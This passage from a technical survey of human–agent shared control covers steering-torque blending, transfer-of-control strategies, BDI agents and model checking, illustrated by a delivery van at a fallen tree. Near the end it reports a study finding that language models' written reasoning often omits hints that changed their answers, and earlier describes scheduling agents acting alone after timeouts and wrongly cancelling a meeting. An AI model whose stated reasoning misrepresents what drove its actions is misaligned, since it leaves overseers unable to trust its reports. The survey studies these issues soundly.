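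In a simple model, the agent's torque acts like a spring, pulling harder the further the wheel is from the agent's target angle. Suppose it pulls with 0.5 newton-metres per degree. If the target is 10 degrees right and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees left, the driver has to resist 10 newton-metres. Capping the agent's torque at 3 newton-metres reduces this to 3. So the driver can overpower the agent only if the designer sets the cap low enough. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) includes a torque that would ideally cancel the learner's, giving the agent full control, though the system can also hand the steering over completely.

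If the driver and the agent steer in opposite directions around a crate in the road, their torques can cancel, just as averaged commands do, but the driver feels the disagreement. The theory therefore assumes that the driver has both hands ready, interprets the push correctly, and has time to respond. Experiments would need to test these assumptions.

Traded control can use the same steering wheel. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the agent's authority drops to zero as soon as the driver applies more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that takes roughly the force needed to hold up a small apple. Once the driver's torque has stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the agent's torque gradually returns. The rule is easy to predict and always lets the driver override the agent, even when the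 driver has jerked the wheel because they were startled.

Designers of blended systems also have to decide how a should change during a trip. Wang and colleagues describe several kinds of rule:

- A piecewise rule sorts situations into safe, dangerous and in between. The driver has full control in the first, the agent in the second, and a blend applies in the third.
- An exponential rule changes the weight smoothly, for example as a driver becomes drowsy. Wang and colleagues warn that one common version can jump abruptly if its denominator changes sign.
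- A U-shaped rule gives most help when the driver is doing very little or a great deal, on the theory that the driver is either inattentive or overloaded.

Each rule relies on a proxy for the driver's state. Some U-shaped designs, for example, measure activity by steering, but even an alert driver hardly steers on a straight road. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) criticises rules based on a single measurement and combines camera images, uncertainty about hidden objects and the operator's hand forces to set the weight. That system moves microscopic objects, so it only suggests what might work in vehicles. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) instead aims to keep the agent's commands as close as possible to the human's while meeting formal safety requirements.

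### Predicting how the driver will respond

The models so far mostly treat the driver's command as given, but drivers react to what the agent does. Some researchers therefore model the driver and agent as players in a game. Each player tries to minimise a cost, usually a mix of effort and distance from a preferred path. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower their own cost by changing their action alone. In a *Stackelberg* game, one player leads and the other responds. In a cooperative game, they minimise a shared cost.

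A Nash equilibrium can be unsafe. In the crate example, suppose the vehicle's sideways position is the sum of the two inputs, and each player minimises the squared distance from their preferred line plus half the square of their own input. At equilibrium, the driver's input is 4 metres to the left and the agent's is 4 metres to the right, so they cancel and the vehicle hits the crate. With a lower weight on input, both push harder and the vehicle still goes straight on. The designer can add a penalty for collisions, but passing on the left and passing on the right may then both be equilibria, and the players still have to settle on the same one.

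Game-theoretic models of shared control usually assume that the driver and the agent are both rational and can estimate each other's aims. Wang and colleagues warn that cooperation may fail if the agent misjudges the driver's intent.

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* models a driver who switches at random between finding the task easy and finding it difficult. The agent has only an imperfect estimate of the driver's state. It adds its acceleration or braking to the driver's, so the driver's command always reaches the car in full. The aim is to prevent a change of speed from growing as it passes to the car behind. A second version also penalises the agent's effort, which makes it intervene less but reduces stability. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this version changed lanes earlier than Level 2 systems had. The rates of switching between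 the two states are fixed, so the model does not cover drivers who gradually learn to rely on the agent's help.

### Asking, buying time and acting alone

With traded control, the agent has to decide when to hand a decision to the operator and how long to wait for an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this with office software. Researchers at the University of Southern California each had an agent, called Friday, which could reschedule a meeting if its user was late. An early version asked the user what to do and decided alone if it got no answer within five minutes. After one of these time-outs, an agent mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

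Their solution was the *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D is an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by a longer period. The agent compares strategies by their expected utility:

EU = ∫ P(t)·[Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which depends on who is in control at the time, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. The deadline is the point after which W stops growing, because the harm from delay is complete. If the agent asks the human and takes control back at time T, the formula becomes:

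EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T)·[Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, respectively. A D action has a fixed cost and slows the growth of W by reducing the elapsed time on which W depends.

In this example, the van at the fallen tree can either ask its operator about crossing the line or turn round by itself and take a long detour. The operator's decision is worth 10 points and the detour 4. Each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 1 point. After four minutes, a recovery truck arrives and the van is in its way, which raises the total waiting penalty to 12 points. At the end of each minute, an operator who has not yet answered has a 40% chance of doing so. The van can also gain two minutes by backing into a gateway, for a penalty of 0.5 points.

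| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: turn round at once | 4.0 |
| H: wait for the operator indefinitely | 6.1 |
| H(1)A: wait one minute, then turn round | 5.4 |
| H(3)A: wait three minutes, then turn round | 6.7 |
| H(3)DH(2)A: wait three minutes, back into the gateway, wait two more, then turn round | 7.1 |

For H(3)A, the operator answers after one, two or three minutes with probabilities 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144, leaving 0.216 for no answer. The expected utility is 0.4 × 9 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.144 × 7 + 0.216 × 1 ≈ 6.7.

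Without the deadline, the agent would have no reason to take control back. Each extra minute of waiting before the deadline loses 1 point but brings a 40% chance of gaining 6, an expected gain of 2.4. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the penalty for waiting rises steadily and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that has handed over control should leave it with the human. The best strategy also depends on the chance of an answer. If the operator is busy with other vans and that chance falls to 10% a minute, turning round at once becomes the best of the five strategies.

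Scerri and colleagues' estimates show that a single fixed strategy can perform very badly. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting alone was worth 41.9, acting alone at once 14.8, and waiting indefinitely −277. The final version of Friday used a *Markov decision process*, a method for finding the best action in each state, taking into account uncertain future outcomes. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier serious mistakes.

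Scheduling mistakes are much easier to undo than driving mistakes. The Friday model also assumed that a user who answered would be right, but a remote operator under time pressure may approve a crossing too quickly. The formula can account for this by making Q_H depend on time, but the designer would need data on how operators perform under pressure. Expected utility should not decide everything, either. Friday's users could forbid particular actions in advance, much as the traffic rule forbids the van from crossing the line without approval.

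An agent also needs to recognise when to ask for help. In one mode of SAFe-Copilot, the car requests help when its possible paths differ too much from one another, or when their average shifts too much between camera frames. Nguyen and colleagues report fewer collisions in simulation than with the agent alone. But a car that consistently mistakes a lorry for open sky will show little of either variation, so it will not request help.

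### When operator and agent want different things

Operators also intervene without being asked, and their commands may conflict with what the agent is doing. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, define a conflict as a mismatch between a plan and its execution, and classify conflicts by which party disrupts the other. An operator's order can contradict the agent's plan, be physically impossible or break a procedure, and an agent's action can contradict the operator's. They object to designs that accept every human command unchanged.

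To detect a conflict, the agent needs a record of what its plan depends on. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) represents these dependencies as a graph of *resources*, which include physical things such as the steering and the battery as well as goals and constraints. A robot driving to a waypoint needs energy, its position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. If the operator grabs the joystick, there is a *pre-emption conflict*, because two tasks need the steering but only one can use it. If the operator then drives too close to a wall, there is a *destruction conflict*, because the safe distance is lost while the plan still needs it.

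What happens next depends on each party's authority over the resource. The lowest degree is *access*, the right to use the resource when it is free. *Pre-emption* is the right to take it from the other party, and a *control guarantee* means that the other party cannot take it back. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, note that if both have only access, each must wait for the other to release the resource. If both can pre-empt, they can keep taking it from each other indefinitely. The 0.2 newton-metre rule avoids this by giving the driver pre-emption and the agent only access.

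In Mercier and colleagues' design, the agent first looks for a new plan that keeps everyone's goals and authority unchanged. After the operator takes the joystick, for example, the robot might plan to resume its trip once the operator has finished. If no such plan exists, the agent looks for one that changes who has authority. For example, when the operator brings the robot closer to a wall than the safe distance, the robot temporarily gains the right to pre-empt the steering and moves away. If that fails too, the agent drops one or more goals.

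The weak point is the agent's assessment of the situation, since a faulty distance sensor could make the robot take over the steering from an operator who is driving safely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) limits the agent more narrowly. The agent resolves a conflict only within a range that its designers have defined. If it cannot do so, it switches to another defined range or transfers control, for example to a driver or remote operator, and gives an explanation. The paper leaves open how an agent should put an order of priorities into practice.

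An explanation helps only if the operator notices it. Mercier and colleagues had 14 people look for targets with a ground robot. While they were controlling it manually, a simulated battery fault made it start returning to base. The screen showed three signs of this, but ten people did not understand the conflict and kept searching. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which a conflict narrows the operator's attention, so the operator misses the information that would resolve it. They also say no model of the human's decision processes is available, so the agent has to rely on indirect signs such as where the operator is looking.

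In a second experiment with 12 people, the robot replaced the operator's panoramic view for four seconds with a message about the battery. Ten people gave up control immediately. The other two understood the message but kept trying to drive because they thought the battery would last, so a clearer display would not have changed their minds. The groups were small, and blanking the view would be risky if the operator were driving in traffic.

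## How a belief-desire-intention agent decides and where a supervisor can intervene

The two operators who kept driving despite the battery warning disagreed with their robot about how long the battery would last. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture stores this estimate as a belief, separate from the goal of returning to base and the plan for getting there. In principle, an operator can then correct one of the three without changing the others.

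### Why the agent stores its intentions

The architecture comes from a dispute in philosophy over whether an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that it is not, because people often settle on plans well before they act. Bratman (1987) then developed a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. Someone who intends to drive to Leeds on Friday may not have chosen a road yet, but has already ruled out lunch in London that day. Someone who only wants to go to Leeds has not ruled out the lunch, since a person can want both.

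In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for software with limited time to reason. The agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do, because a filter discards options that clash with those plans before the agent compares them. An override lets a clashing option through if it looks important enough. For example, a van on its afternoon round would skip a request to collect a parcel in the opposite direction, but it would still pull over for an ambulance.

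In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff made an engineering case for the same idea, using air traffic control. The wind can change while a computer is working out the best landing order. Under classical decision theory, the computer would start again after every change, and the wind might change again before it finished. A conventional program would carry on to the end even if its plan no longer made sense. An agent that stores its current plan can keep to it and reconsider only when something significant happens. OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, worked this way. Its sequencing agent kept a landing order, even if the wind changed, until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its assigned time.

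The three terms refer to stored data, with no suggestion that the software has feelings:

- *Beliefs* are the agent's information about the likely state of the world, and they can be false.
- *Desires* are the objectives it has been given or has generated, and they can conflict. *Goals* are the desires it has chosen to pursue, which must be compatible with one another and achievable as far as the agent can tell.
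- *Intentions* are the courses of action it has committed itself to.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presents a logic that distinguishes an agent's intentions from their expected side effects. A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. Likewise, a van can intend to pass a tree and expect to hold up a bus without intending the delay. An operator who sees only a list of the van's intentions will not see the expected delay, so the display also needs to show what the agent expects to happen.

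### One reasoning cycle

Rao and Georgeff's 1995 interpreter repeats the same steps for as long as the agent runs:

1. It reads a queue of events and lists the options they open up.
2. It selects some of those options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next action, if an intention calls for one.
5. It collects new events from outside.
6. It drops goals and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

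In its ideal form, this loop would require the agent to work out everything that follows from its beliefs, which no program can always do. Practical systems therefore simplify it in three ways. They store only simple facts about the present, so a van can hold the belief "lane blocked" but not "that is either a tree or a shadow". They choose among plans that people wrote in advance. They represent an intention as a stack of partly completed plans, with the current subplan on top.

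Each plan has a *trigger* (the event that makes it relevant), a *context condition* (which must hold for the agent to choose it), and a *body* of actions and subgoals. People can add a plan for a new situation without rewriting the others. When plans replaced Fortran rules in a simulation of air combat, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months. However, the agent's ability to handle situations is limited by the plans in its library.

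### The fallen tree as a plan library

A very small library for the delivery van could look like this:

| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lane blocked | The object can move by itself | Stop; wait until the lane is clear |
| Pass | Lane blocked | The object is fixed and the other lane is free | Stop; get approval; check for oncoming traffic; drive round; return to lane |
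| Detour | Lane blocked | The map shows another route | Stop; turn round; take the other route |
| Hold | Lane blocked | None | Stop; switch on the hazard lights; report the position |
| Ask | Goal of getting approval | The radio link works | Send images and the proposed path; wait up to three minutes for a yes |

When the van comes round the corner after the storm, the agent goes through these steps:

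1. *Perceive.* The cameras and radar pick up a large, motionless object across the lane.
2. *Update beliefs.* The agent deletes "lane clear" and adds "lane blocked", "object fixed" and "other lane free".
3. *Raise an event.* The new belief "lane blocked" goes into the event queue.
4. *Select a plan.* Four plans have the right trigger. Wait drops out because a tree cannot move by itself. Pass, Detour and Hold all qualify, and the agent takes Pass because the designer listed it first.
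5. *Commit.* Pass goes on the stack above the delivery plan, which is now on hold.
6. *Act.* The van stops. The next step, getting approval, is a subgoal, so it raises an event of its own. The agent selects Ask and puts it on top of the stack.
7. *Handle the result.* If the operator says yes, Ask leaves the stack and Pass continues with the traffic check. Once the van is back in its lane, Pass leaves the stack too, and the delivery resumes.

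If the operator says no or doesn't answer within three minutes, Ask fails, and so does Pass, which cannot continue without approval. The agent returns to the event "lane blocked", rules out Pass, and picks Detour. This is the H(3)A strategy from the transfer-of-control example, produced here by an ordinary rule for handling failed plans. If the map shows no other route, only Hold remains.

The agent tests a plan's context condition when it selects the plan, but in most implementations it does not keep testing it. "Other lane free" may be true when the van stops and false two minutes later, when the operator answers, so Pass includes a separate traffic check. That check also covers only one moment. If a cyclist appears after the van has pulled out, a faster braking system has to respond without waiting for the next reasoning cycle.

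### Where the operator can intervene

The operator can change the outcome at five points in this process. The effects of a mistake differ a good deal between them.

| Intervention | Example of a mistake | What gets through | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a belief | The operator relabels a cyclist as a swinging branch | Every plan and check that relies on that belief | A braking system that uses the raw sensor data |
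| Add or drop a goal | The operator sends the van to the wrong depot | A wasted trip | Context conditions and traffic rules along the way |
| Choose or forbid a plan | The operator forbids Detour when it is the only way out | A needless stop | Another applicable plan, if there is one |
| Approve an action | The operator approves the crossing without seeing the cyclist | One unsafe crossing | The agent's own traffic check |
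| Change a constraint | The operator lets the van cross solid lines whenever its lane is blocked | Every later crossing that the agent misjudges | The agent's own traffic check, each time |

**Correcting a belief** is the most precise intervention when the operator is right. If the "tree" is a shadow, deleting that belief removes the reason for stopping, and the van drives on without any special permission. But a false correction also disables the agent's veto. If the operator tells the agent that a cyclist is a branch, the traffic check finds nothing wrong. A correction should therefore apply to one object for a short time. It also has to persist when the next camera image arrives, or the agent will detect the "tree" again.

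When an operator **adds or drops a goal**, the agent still has to find a safe way to carry out the instruction, so most mistakes cause delays. The exception is dropping a goal that the agent has to maintain throughout the trip, such as keeping a safe distance from pedestrians, which would remove a protection from every plan.

Letting the operator choose a plan is fairly safe as long as the agent still tests the plan's context condition. If the operator can force Pass when the other lane is occupied, the intervention is closer to remote driving. Forbidding plans can also be dangerous, even though it only narrows the agent's options. For example, a van on a railway crossing would have to stay there if every plan except Hold were forbidden.

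Approving an action affects only one manoeuvre if the software ties the approval to that manoeuvre and lets it expire. If the approval simply sets "crossing allowed" to true, that setting might still be true when the vehicle reaches the next tree.

**Changing a constraint** has the longest-lasting effect. Suppose 10 of 200 blocked lanes are unsafe to cross and, as in the earlier example, the agent misjudges 5% of unsafe crossings and the operator 2%. If both must agree each time and their errors are independent, the expected number of unsafe crossings is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01. If the operator grants a standing permission instead, they no longer check each lane, and the number rises to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, fifty times as many. The expected number of unsafe crossings also grows with the number of vans the permission covers.

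Ordinary BDI software supports few of these interventions. In *Application of the GORITE BDI Framework to Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Noorunnisa, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) say an operator would need to be able to start, pause and resume a goal, inspect and change the beliefs behind it, look back at earlier beliefs, and add, delete or reorder goals. The agent must also be able to pause itself and ask for help. Traditional frameworks do not support interrupting a plan, and they treat a goal as an event that triggers a plan and then disappears, so there may be no stored goal to display when the operator asks what the van is trying to achieve. The paper's list does not cover forbidding a plan or changing a standing rule, which an operator would want to do when the same mistake keeps happening.

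### How readily the agent should drop a plan

An operator's message often gives the agent a reason to abandon what it is doing. Whether it does depends on its *commitment strategy*. Rao and Georgeff defined three in 1991. In the simplified notation below, p is the result the agent intends, and U means "until".

| Strategy | Rule | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | INTEND(p) U BEL(p) | it believes it has succeeded |
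| Single-minded | INTEND(p) U [BEL(p) or not BEL(p is possible)] | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | INTEND(p) U [BEL(p) or not GOAL(p)] | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose the van has started its detour when the operator reports that a flood has closed the road ahead. A single-minded agent accepts the new belief and drops the plan. A blind agent keeps going, and under the 1995 definition it even rejects beliefs that conflict with its commitments. If the operator instead reports that the customer has cancelled, only an open-minded agent turns back. A single-minded agent carries on because the delivery is still possible.

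Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe it has succeeded, if it also satisfies their basic axioms. Such an agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and one of the axioms says that no agent keeps an intention forever, so it must eventually form that belief. If success is impossible, the agent can satisfy these rules only by forming a false belief. A van built this way would have to believe it had arrived at an address it could not reach. Proving that the agent actually succeeds requires the further assumption that its beliefs are true.

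The agent also needs a rule for how often to reconsider its plan. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed quickly.

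The same trade-off applies to the detour. Suppose it has ten junctions, and reconsidering the route takes six seconds at each, or a minute in total. If an avoidable road closure would delay the van by 20 minutes, the checks save time on average only when the chance of such a closure is above 1 in 20. A design that reconsiders only when a relevant message arrives, such as a flood warning or a call from the operator, would spend less time on checks.

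The van should use different strategies at different stages. While it is standing at the tree, it loses little by reconsidering, so it should be open-minded and cautious, and the operator should be able to cancel the crossing with a word. Once it is halfway past the tree, on the wrong side of the road, dropping the plan could leave it facing oncoming traffic. At that point, "stop" should usually make the agent choose between finishing the manoeuvre and backing out, unless something is directly in front of it. Rao and Georgeff describe a similar mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has already chosen.

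The agent can also keep an interrupted plan on its stack and resume it later. It should first test the context condition again, because conditions on the road may have changed while the van was paused for the operator to deal with another one.

### Joint intentions and the duty to report

The commitment strategies above apply to one agent. When two parties share a task, each can learn something the other does not know. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with a convoy of two cars, in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to play their part only for as long as the other does. If A realises he does not know where B lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. The plan can fail even when neither driver has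 given up, because each may think the other has.

Levesque and colleagues therefore define a stronger state, the *joint persistent goal*. Two parties have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, if:

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both want p to become true;
- until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that q no longer holds, each keeps at least a *weak goal* of achieving p.

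A party with a weak goal p is either still pursuing p, or has discovered that p is true or impossible and is trying to make this mutually known. This last condition creates the duty to report. In the convoy example, B may stop following A once he knows the way, but he must still signal. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, argue that this extra communication is worthwhile because it lets the team share the work without breaking up over misunderstandings. Tambe (1997) later used the convoy example in developing a general model of teamwork for software agents.

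The van and its operator share the goal of getting the van past the tree. If a farmer drags the tree away while the operator is still studying the images, the van should report that the problem has gone, so that the operator can turn to another vehicle. An operator who learns that the road is closed further on should tell the van instead of leaving its request unanswered. Klein and colleagues' "Basic Compact" includes a similar duty.

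The theory gives neither party the authority to cancel the goal, but the reason q can provide a way to do so. If the van pursues the crossing only because the operator wants it, the operator can end the joint commitment by dropping that wish and making sure the van knows.

The weak point is communication. Levesque and colleagues assume that the parties can always reach mutual belief, and set aside cases where this fails. On a country road, the van's message may not arrive. An acknowledgement helps, but whoever sends the last message cannot be sure it arrived, however many acknowledgements the two sides exchange. They suggest an expiry date as one possible escape clause. For example, an approval could lapse after 30 seconds, so that a lost "cancel" message does little harm if the van has not yet moved. The duty must also cover only goals that the two parties share, to limit the effort spent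 on coordination.

### Architectures built for mixed teams

Several research groups have built software that handles coordination separately from control of the vehicle or machine. One approach gives each person a *proxy agent*, like the Friday assistants that rescheduled meetings. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues designed proxies for astronauts whose air and water systems are mostly automated. A proxy tracks its user's role, location and current task, and uses them to decide which events to pass on and how. It also checks whether the user is authorised to give a command, resolves conflicts when two people command the same system, and prepares the automation for manual work. The control agents in this design are not BDI agents, so a proxy does not depend on one kind of control software.

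In a remote-operation centre, a proxy could keep two operators from giving the same van different answers, and it could hold back a routine report while its operator is dealing with a blocked road. But it also adds another place where information can get lost. If the proxy wrongly decides that a van's message can wait, the operator will not know that a decision was needed.

Van Diggelen and colleagues put the teamwork functions into SAIL, a separate layer developed by the Dutch research organisation TNO that sits between people and existing autonomous systems. SAIL's main tool for directing an agent is the *work agreement*, which obliges or forbids the agent to do something in a given situation. For example, a work agreement might require a drone to report possible hostile targets or forbid it to fly over a village. Work agreements cover the standing rules that are missing from Noorunnisa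 and colleagues' list.

Orders in SAIL are "soft directives". A drone ordered to return to the command post can reply that its battery is too low to get there, propose another route if the current one is under fire, or ask which task comes first if it still has a photograph to take. An agent can also reject a proposed work agreement. That is reasonable for a request to take another photograph, but a van should not be able to reject the rule against crossing a solid line.

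To put an agreement into effect, SAIL uses *semantic anchors*, which link a term such as "turn left" to something in the vehicle's own software. In the simplest case, the anchor switches off permission for left turns. If the vehicle steers by a map that scores how desirable each position is, the anchor lowers the scores on the left. This second version is weaker, because the vehicle may still turn left if every other direction scores even lower, although the operator's screen shows "prohibited". Designers therefore have to check how an anchor affects the vehicle's behaviour as well as whether it translates the term.

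Van Diggelen and colleagues built a prototype with simulated surveillance drones. The base commander sees almost nothing on the screens until the drones find something suspicious, and then the camera images appear. The prototype shows that the parts can work together, but the paper reports no comparison with a simpler interface.

GORITE, the framework that Noorunnisa and colleagues used, changes the BDI agent itself. It stores each goal as a lasting object in a to-do list that the operator can open and edit. Task data can keep their earlier values, so the operator can look back at what the agent believed when it made a choice. Noorunnisa and colleagues tried this on three short scenes from a war game. In two, the operator interrupts platoons on the move and gives one a new route. In the third, a platoon detects enemy movement, pauses itself and asks for advice. The operator adds a waiting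 goal, and the platoon continues.

The platoons stop only at *checkpoints*, which the designers placed at the waypoints. This avoids interrupting a task at an awkward moment but delays the response. A van travelling at 10 metres per second with checkpoints 200 metres apart may take up to 20 seconds to react to "pause". Good places for the van's checkpoints would be just before it crosses the line and just after it returns to its lane, with a separate emergency stop for everything else. GORITE can also check for a pause at every time step, but the case study did not use this option. The study simulated movement only as a timed delay in the software. It shows that programmers can make a BDI agent interruptible, but it included no experiments with operators, so it does not show whether people would interrupt the agent at the right moments.

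BDI agents have also controlled real aircraft. In 2005, Samin Karim and Clint Heinze described a controller for the Avatar, a small uninhabited aircraft, built with the commercial BDI framework JACK. The agent made the mission decisions and left the flying to an autopilot. This division suits BDI software, whose reasoning cycle is too slow and irregular to keep an aircraft stable. But it also limits what an operator can learn from the stored intentions, since an intention such as "Fly to waypoint 4" does not show how well the autopilot is correcting for a crosswind.

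JACK's team extension lets a group of vehicles have its own beliefs, goals and intentions, and the group can change its members during a mission. Noorunnisa and colleagues consider this sufficient if the operator only delegates tasks. An operator who wants to pause and inspect a task needs more, because JACK still represents goals as transient events.

### Learned driving policies and language models

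Many newer vehicles rely on a *learned driving policy*, a neural network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and speed commands. Its main advantage over a plan library is flexibility, since nobody has to write a plan for each case. The library above has no plan for a tree that blocks only half the lane, so the van would ask to cross the line even if it could squeeze past on its own side. A network trained on many narrow gaps might drive through. The drawback is that nobody can look up which plan the network is following.

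An operator can still stop a vehicle controlled by a neural network, approve a manoeuvre or change its destination. Correcting a belief is harder, because the network may not store "this is a tree" in any one place. Van Diggelen and colleagues called it an open question how to link their agreements to neural networks, which represent each thing as a pattern of activity across many elements. Designers can avoid part of the problem by using learned software to detect objects and follow a path, and a BDI agent to choose between waiting, passing and turning back. The operator can then correct the object list and inspect the choice of manoeuvre. The detection and path-following networks remain hard to inspect, and the vehicle is less flexible than it would be with a fully learned policy.

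Language models can also translate for operators, who do not naturally speak in triggers and context conditions. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses a language model for the conversation with people and leaves the reasoning to BDI agents. The translation is a new source of error. For example, "Don't wait for the tractor" could mean that the van should take the detour or that it should pass the tree now. The agent can reduce the risk by showing the operator the formal instruction before acting on it.

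A language model could also draft a new plan when nothing in the library fits, as with the half-blocked lane. But the draft might lack a condition that an experienced engineer would have included, such as the width of the gap. It seems safer to treat such a plan as a proposal for the operator than to add it to the library automatically. Another advantage of the fixed library is that engineers can test it in advance with model checking, which searches every sequence of events that a formal model allows.

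In a more radical design, the language model is the agent and writes out its beliefs, goals and intentions before it acts. Its sentence "I intend to wait for the cyclist" and its driving command are separate outputs, and the sentence need not determine the command, although the model may look just like a BDI agent on the operator's screen. In BDI software, by contrast, the interpreter runs whatever is on the intention stack. If the stack contains Pass, the agent is executing Pass, and if the operator deletes it, Pass ends.

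A plausible account of a decision can leave out something that influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested language models by giving them questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These were test questions, not driving decisions, and both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current vehicle.

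Designers can test whether a vehicle's stated intention controls what it does by changing only that intention. If the text changes from "wait" to "pass" and the vehicle still waits, the text was not controlling it. A BDI agent should pass this test at the level of plans because it acts by carrying out its intentions, but it can still be wrong about the road. If its camera software has missed the cyclist, the stack will accurately show that the van is about to pull out, and the operator will have to spot the cyclist on the video.

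## What formal verification shows about agents that report to a supervisor

An operator who sees "get approval" on a BDI agent's intention stack may want assurance that the van will always wait for an answer. Testing gives only limited assurance, because a fault may appear only after a sequence of events that nobody thought to try. In *model checking*, software lists all the states that a program can reach and checks whether a given property holds throughout.

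### Checking every reachable state

A state is a snapshot of the program at one moment, including the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible sequence of steps. It stops following a branch when it reaches a state it has already visited, so the search ends if the number of states is finite. The checker then either confirms the property or produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that violates the property.

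Engineers write the properties in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| □p | p holds now and at every later moment | Whenever the van is crossing the line, it has approval |
| ◇p | p holds at some moment, now or later | The van gets back into its lane |
| p W q | p holds unless q happens first | The van stays put unless it receives approval |

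If the programmer forgot to make the agent delete the belief "crossing allowed" after a crossing, every test with one fallen tree would still succeed. With two trees in the model, the checker would produce a counterexample in which the van passes the second tree without asking.

A van that never moves would satisfy the first and third properties in the table. Engineers therefore need both *safety* properties, which rule out bad events, and *liveness* properties, which require good events to happen eventually.

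The main obstacle to formal verification is the number of states. Ten yes-or-no sensor readings have 1,024 possible combinations each time the agent checks the road. Over three checks, there are about a billion possible sequences of readings, although many of them lead to the same state.

### What the agent believes and what is true

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) make the verification problem smaller by checking the decision-making agent without a detailed model of the vehicle or its surroundings. They replace "nothing bad ever happens", □¬bad, with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", □B¬bad, where B stands for the agent's belief. They aim to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Their checker, AJPF, runs the actual agent program with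 every combination of the chosen perceptions and messages, including some that are physically implausible.

One example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. Formal verification shows that a robot that never believes it sees the person will eventually believe it has visited every square. Proving that it actually finds the person requires three further assumptions: the sensors are right, the motors work, and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two may never be in the same square at the same time. The method makes such assumptions explicit, so an engineer or regulator can dispute them.

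Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise-control agent that shares the pedals with a driver. The driver can always brake, but the car accelerates only if the agent believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. They confirmed that this rule holds for every combination of pedal signals, including braking and accelerating at once. But the rule would also hold in a car whose faulty sensor never reported a safe distance. That car would not accelerate even if the driver needed to get out of a lorry's way.

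The satellite example is closer to supervision, although the supervisor is another agent. Each satellite takes up a position in a formation and reports to a leader. Formal verification showed that a satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes it is in the position the leader assigned. The leader can therefore rely on the message to reflect what the satellite believes, but whether that belief is correct depends on the satellite's sensors.

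Model checking exposed cases that the satellite program did not handle, even though the program had already been tested in simulation and on physical hardware. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The programmers added plans for both. This is good evidence that model checking can find errors that testing misses, especially when information changes quickly.

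Formal verification is also slow. With no thruster failures, one check covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes.

### Status, progress and alerts

An agent can act correctly on its beliefs and still leave its operator uncertain about its behaviour. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies model checking to what the agent shows a human teammate. It uses CAN, a compact BDI language with features similar to those of mainstream BDI languages.

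In plain CAN, the agent discards an intention once it can take no further step with it, whether the plan succeeded or failed, and keeps no record of which. If "get past the tree" disappears from a van's list of intentions, the operator cannot tell whether the van has passed the tree or failed to.

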